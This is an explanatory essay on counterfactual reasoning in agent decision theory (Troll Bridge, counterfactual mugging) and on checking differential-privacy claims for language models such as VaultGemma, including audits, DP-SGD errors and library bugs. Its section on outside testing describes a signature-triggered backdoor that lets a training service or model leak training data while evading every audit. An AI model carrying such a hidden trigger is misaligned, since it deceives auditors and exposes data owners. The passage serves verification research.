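Differential privacy leaves the same question open for individual outputs. Randomised response at ε = 1 gives Alice's true answer 73% of the time, and two different devices can achieve this:

- The first tells her to give the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time.
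- The second tells her to give the true answer 46% of the time, to say "yes" 27% of the time and to say "no" 27% of the time.

Both devices have the same probabilities and the same ε. Suppose Alice's true answer had been different but the device's instruction had stayed the same. Her reported answer would always have changed with the first device, but only 46% of the time with the second. The privacy guarantee limits how much the probabilities can change, but it doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion.

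### A replacement with reflective oracles

Stiennon replaced the withdrawn proposal with an agent that chooses among thin counterfactuals by how good their outcomes are. The new setting uses reflective oracles, from Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world, and Stiennon used the oracle to give an agent accurate beliefs about itself.

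In Stiennon's setting, the environment draws a hidden state S and decides whether to force the agent to explore. The agent sees an observation O that encodes both, but it does not know the code. It reports an expected payoff for every action, and the environment carries out the action with the highest one unless exploration overrides it. Each candidate code is a thin counterfactual, and the agent uses one as follows:

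1. Use the code to work out S from the observation.
2. Forget the observation but remember S.
3. Condition on the action. Without the observation, the agent no longer knows whether it will explore, so every action still has a positive probability.

The agent picks the code that would give it the highest average payoff. This seems circular, since "would give" is itself a counterfactual. Stiennon answers that the agent is a program, and a program has a thick counterfactual of its own because one can calculate what it does with a different code. Tschantz and colleagues rely on the same fact when they change a record.

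Stiennon proved two theorems about this agent. Let r be the exploration rate and $U_{\max}$ the limit on the size of the payoff. When the agent is not exploring, its estimate for the action it actually takes is within $4U_{\max}\sqrt{r}$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\sqrt{r}$. At r = 1%, this allows an error of 40% of $U_{\max}$ with 90% confidence. At r = 0.01%, the error is at most 4% with 99% confidence. The second theorem gives the average payoff:

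$$E[U]=\frac{r}{|A|}\sum_a E[U\mid A=a]+(1-r)\,E\big[\max_a E[U\mid A=a,S]\big],$$

where |A| is the number of actions. Except when exploration interferes, the agent does as well as one that knows the hidden state and the expected payoff of every action. The proof is short. The true code is one of the candidates, using it gives this payoff, and no agent can do better.

The theorems show only that the code the agent chooses yields as high a payoff as the true code, not that it is the true code. The agent's estimates for the actions it rejects may be wrong, as long as they don't lead it to a worse choice. The setting is also narrower than the problem with the bit X, because the payoff may depend only on the action and the hidden state. In the earlier problem, it also depended on how likely the predictor thought one-boxing was.

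### Troll Bridge and counterfactual mugging

Stiennon named two problems that the new agent does not solve. The first is Troll Bridge, which Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, explains and credits mostly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. A troll blows up the bridge, at a cost of 10 points, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. One version concerns an agent that crosses whenever it gives crossing a probability of zero, a rule meant to stop it from ruling out actions in advance. The troll counts this rule as a bad reason. The agent can then reason as follows:

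1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. The agent would then expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would cross only because of its special rule.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to an explosion.
4. A proof of the explosion would therefore make the explosion real. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself.

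The agent concludes that crossing means an explosion and never crosses. Reducing the damage from 10 points to a millionth of a point makes no difference, because the agent is certain of the explosion. Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes random crossings. According to Demski, an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

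One reader thought it reasonable for the agent to refuse to cross. In the version where the agent needs a proof before it acts, it can cross only after proving, in effect, that its own logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane, and cannot reject it by assuming that only an insane player would make it. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

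Stiennon's setting can't represent Troll Bridge because the troll responds to why the agent crosses, not only to whether it does. Stiennon expected the agent to be afraid to cross in an extended setting, and suggested exploring at every stage of a logical inductor, but had not worked this out.

The second problem is counterfactual mugging, where an agent can gain by committing to a sacrifice in a situation that may not arise. Garrabrant describes a related case. The agent sees a random bit b and takes either $5 or $10. When b = 1, it also gets a large reward, say $100, if a powerful predictor that does not know b expects it to take the $5 when b = 0. The best plan is to take $5 when b = 0 and $10 when b = 1, which averages $57.50. But once the agent has seen b = 0, it gains nothing by taking the $5, so it takes the $10. The predictor foresees this, so the agent never gets the large reward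 and receives $10 every time.

People face similar choices when keeping secrets. Someone who always refuses to discuss a subject, even with nothing to hide, can more easily keep a secret about it later. An agent with ordinary probabilities can solve the problem by choosing a complete plan before it sees b. Garrabrant explains that this does not work for logical inductors, because their beliefs do not come from a fixed starting point that an agent could return to. Stiennon's agent also acts on what it has observed, so it misses the reward.

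### Later attempts

Nobody appears to have revived the privacy construction. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists other approaches to the original problem, including agents that choose a general policy instead of a single action. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski wrote that an agent may reasonably refuse to cross the bridge in Troll Bridge if it thinks its logic is probably inconsistent, but that a solution should not make it refuse regardless of that belief. Demski had not yet constructed such an agent. Forum discussions have also considered inductors that follow logic more loosely, so that a proof no longer forces the market to assign its conclusion a high probability at once. This can block the argument about the bridge, but it does not by itself determine which facts to hold fixed.

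The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent considers what would follow if its own decision procedure gave a different output. That supposition is again mathematically false, and the theory gives no method for calculating its consequences. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes the other action, which is an ordinary possibility because such agents can exist. The agent would still have to decide what else is true in that case, including whether X or X xor A stays the same.

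## How can anyone check that a claimed guarantee holds?

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produced a model, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished model. A claimed ε can be wrong because of a bug or a gap in the proof, or it can be correct but apply to something other than what a user wants to protect. VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in September 2025, is a useful example because Google published its ε, unit of privacy and accounting method.

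VaultGemma, with one billion parameters, was at its release the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) give ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a 1,024-token sequence as the unit of privacy. The 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion such sequences, so δ is about 1/n, where n is the number of sequences. The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n.

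The model is much weaker than Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without privacy. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds a similar loss in factual accuracy. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 averaged 50.4% on FactScore, a measure of how much of a model's text is factually correct.

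### When a fact appears in many sequences

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain what the unit means in practice in *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model. If a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. The claim about a single sequence is somewhat overstated, because ε = 2 allows that sequence to raise an answer's probability from 1% to 7.4%.

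Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. For seven copies, group privacy gives ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵, which rules out almost nothing. Long documents have the same problem even when sampled once, because a document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences. Sinha and McKenna say protecting whole users would be better when data clearly belong to particular users.

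Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no memorised passages. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

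Both results are compatible with the guarantee, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge. Google drew its passages uniformly, so most of them probably had few copies in the training data, while the later test used passages for which protection of single sequences is weakest. Diwan and colleagues had no access to Google's training data, so they could not count how often the model was trained on each passage.

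### Turning an attack into a lower bound

A privacy audit tries to show that the true ε is higher than the claimed one. It uses the fact that ε limits how well anyone can guess whether a record was in the data:

1. Choose two neighbouring datasets, one of which contains a planted record, called a canary.
2. Train many models on each dataset, with fresh randomness every time.
3. Guess from each model whether the canary was present, for example by checking how confident the model is on it.
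4. Count the errors, and calculate upper confidence limits α on the false-positive rate and β on the false-negative rate.
5. Conclude that

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{1-\delta-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and guesses "present" for 300 of the first group and 50 of the second. These rates of 30% and 5% would suggest ε ≈ ln 6 ≈ 1.8. With 95% confidence, the true rates are at least 27.2% for the first group and at most 6.54% for the second, so ε is at least ln(0.272/0.0654) ≈ 1.42 and the auditor can reject the developer's claim.

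An audit of this size could never reject a claim of ε = 8. Even if all 2,000 guesses were right, the true error rates could still be as high as 0.37%, and the lower bound would be only 5.6. To reject the claim, the auditor would need about 11,000 models of each kind, all guessed correctly. Training thousands of large language models is infeasible, so researchers have developed audits that need only one training run. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes the software library used for VaultGemma. The library can also calculate audit measurements at each training step.

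If an audit finds no violation, a better attack might still find one. The result also depends on what the auditor can see. The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes that an attacker sees every intermediate model, but most users see only the final one. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) calls it an open problem whether hiding the intermediate models makes neural network training more private. If an attack on a final model reveals much less than the claimed ε allows, the attack may be weak or the model may be more private than the proof guarantees.

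### Which datasets count as neighbours?

Most software for private training calculates ε for adding or removing a record. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) audited the stronger requirement that replacing a record should also make little difference. Replacing a record can change the sum of clipped gradients twice as much as removing it if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions.

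One of their attacks first finds the model parameter that normally changes least during training. It then plants one of two canary gradients, which push this parameter in opposite directions as far as clipping allows. The parameter's final value shows which canary was planted. The measured leakage closely matched the ε calculated for replacing a record, but exceeded the ε calculated for adding or removing one. The excess was not caused by a software bug, since the ε for adding or removing a record does not bound the leakage from replacing one.

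In general, a guarantee of (ε, δ) for adding or removing a record implies a guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for replacing one. VaultGemma's accounting replaces a sequence with an empty one, which Pradhan and colleagues treat as equivalent in meaning to removal. The general rule therefore gives VaultGemma a guarantee of ε = 4 and δ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for replacing one sequence with another. A direct calculation for DP-SGD can give a lower figure than the general rule.

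The difference matters when an attacker knows that someone contributed data and wants to learn what they contributed, such as which of two answers a labeller preferred. It also matters for poisoning, because altering an existing record replaces it, and a developer who calculated ε for adding or removing records has to count a replacement as two changes.

### An error in the analysis of DP-SGD

DP-SGD adds noise to a sum of gradients and then divides by the expected batch size, which is the sampling rate times the number of records. The usual proof covers only the noisy sum and treats the division as harmless post-processing. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, point out that adding a record also changes the number of records, so the divisor depends on the private data.

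With four records instead of five, the divisor is 20% smaller and the noise on every parameter is 25% larger. An observer can learn little about the size of the noise from one parameter. But if the network has 26,000 parameters and the observer can subtract the gradients, they can estimate the size of the noise to within about 0.4% and easily tell which dataset the developer used. The leak grows with the number of parameters, but the usual bound does not depend on that number.

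Wang and colleagues calculated the guarantee with the division included. In some settings, an observer who misses half of the real cases could have a false-positive rate below 20%, while the usual analysis puts it above 40%. Their calculation gives the exact leakage when every step uses all the data, but only a proven upper bound when the batches are random.

They also audited four published training methods, using 10,000 trials for each result, and found that all four leaked more than the usual analysis allows. These audits covered a single training step on datasets of four and five records, chosen to make the leak as visible as possible, so they do not show how much a realistic training run leaks. With 60,000 records, the noise changes by only one part in 60,000. In a network with 1.5 million parameters, an observer can measure the noise from one step to about one part in 1,700, which is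 far too coarse to detect that change. After 10,000 steps the precision would be about one part in 170,000, which is enough, but only for an observer who sees every step and knows which records were in each batch.

The problem disappears if the divisor is the same for both neighbouring datasets. A developer can choose the divisor without looking at the data, or define neighbouring datasets so that they are always the same size. VaultGemma's accounting defines them this way, so this error should not affect its ε.

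### Bugs in the software

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. Access to the code let them check it piece by piece. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset but substitutes the recorded outputs. Any later calculation that should use only private outputs must now give the same result. If the result differs, data have bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

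The bugs were often simple. One library clipped extreme values but then calculated its result from the original data. Another applied two private operations to the same column but counted only one, so its real privacy loss could be 2ε. A third could set the noise to zero. In Opacus, Meta's library for private training, the tool flagged the use of the private dataset's size. An earlier audit had measured an ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset where the library reported 1.2, though the two agreed on large datasets. Cebere and colleagues found no violation in the library behind VaultGemma, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't prove that the library has none.

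### Why testing from outside is not enough

All these tests assume that the developer is honest. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (December 2025) proves that a dishonest training service could break differential privacy in a way that no outside test would detect:

1. The service treats a small part of every submitted dataset as a message and a digital signature.
2. If the signature is valid, the service trains without any privacy, or simply returns the data.
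3. Otherwise, it trains with differential privacy as promised.

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. An auditor without the key will see only properly private training, no matter how many datasets they submit. The same trick works on a finished model, which can answer normally until a query contains a valid signature and then output its training data. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, as does much of internet security.

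In the paper's alternative, the developer proves that each important step was correct without revealing the data or the model. The developer first makes a cryptographic commitment to the data, which fixes the data but keeps them secret. Training then proceeds in about log₂ n phases. In each phase, the developer finds a near-minimum of a convex loss, then proves that the gradient there is small enough and that the added noise has the right distribution. Checking that a point is close to the minimum takes less work than finding it. The verifier checks n gradients in total, while the fastest known private training can need around $n^{1.5}$ gradients for convex losses with sharp corners.

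For logistic regression on a dataset the size of MNIST, the check took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. The tested version does not yet let the general public run the check, and it works only for convex losses, which rules out neural networks.

For a neural network trained with DP-SGD, the verifier would have to repeat the training calculations to check the random batches, the clipping and the noise at every step. VaultGemma's training had 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences each, so the verifier would have to recompute about 52 billion gradients. Even a complete cryptographic proof would show only that the developer ran the stated algorithm. Cebere and colleagues note that it would not show whether the privacy theorem for that algorithm is correct. An implementation with the divisor problem could therefore pass.

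### Data outside the accounting

The guarantee covers only the records that went through the private procedure. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 with DP-SGD at ε = 2, 4 and 8, then gave the models 1,500 new prompts and tried to identify each one from the model's internal activity. Every attempt succeeded at every ε. Differentially private training does not protect what users type later, so a company that stores a model's internal activity needs a separate defence for it.

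The privacy accounting often leaves out pretraining data too. Many developers start from a model pretrained on public text without differential privacy and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. The resulting ε does not cover the pretraining text, which may include personal information that its subjects never meant to publish. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. Similarly, the ε for fine-tuning, however small, does not limit the effect of a poisoned document in the pretraining data. VaultGemma avoids most of this problem, but it uses an existing tokenizer that Google built without differential privacy.

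A claimed ε can easily leave out the trial runs used to choose settings. If a developer does ten trial runs at ε = 2 and then a final run at ε = 2, all on the same data, simple composition gives a total ε of 22. If the trial runs had no noise, there may be no finite total. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* notes that developers can instead use algorithms that choose the settings privately.

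To plan VaultGemma's training, Google tried seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level it studied. The stated ε covers only the final run. If the trials used the same text, a full accounting would include them too. A choice among seven learning rates conveys less than three bits of information, so it probably reveals little about any one sequence, but the proof does not cover it.

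### What ε = 2, 8 or 50 means for a safety claim

Suppose a developer wants to show that no single training record can push the probability of a harmful output above 1%. The guarantee limits only the ratio between the probabilities with and without the record, so the developer also has to show that the output is rare enough without it. The table gives the highest acceptable probability without the record, ignoring δ, and the number of tests, all without failures, needed to show with 95% confidence that the actual probability is no higher.

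| ε | Largest factor | Highest probability without the record | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.14% | 2,200 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 0.0003% | 890,000 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

As with the bound on poisoning, these probabilities include the randomness of training, so each test would need a newly trained model. Even 2,200 training runs are impractical for a large language model.

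At ε = 2, the guarantee still meaningfully limits one record's influence. At ε = 8, it helps only with outputs that are already extremely rare, and at ε = 50, no feasible amount of testing could make it useful. The noise may still stop real attacks at these values, and the full curve of (ε, δ) pairs may give a much stronger guarantee than the single reported pair.
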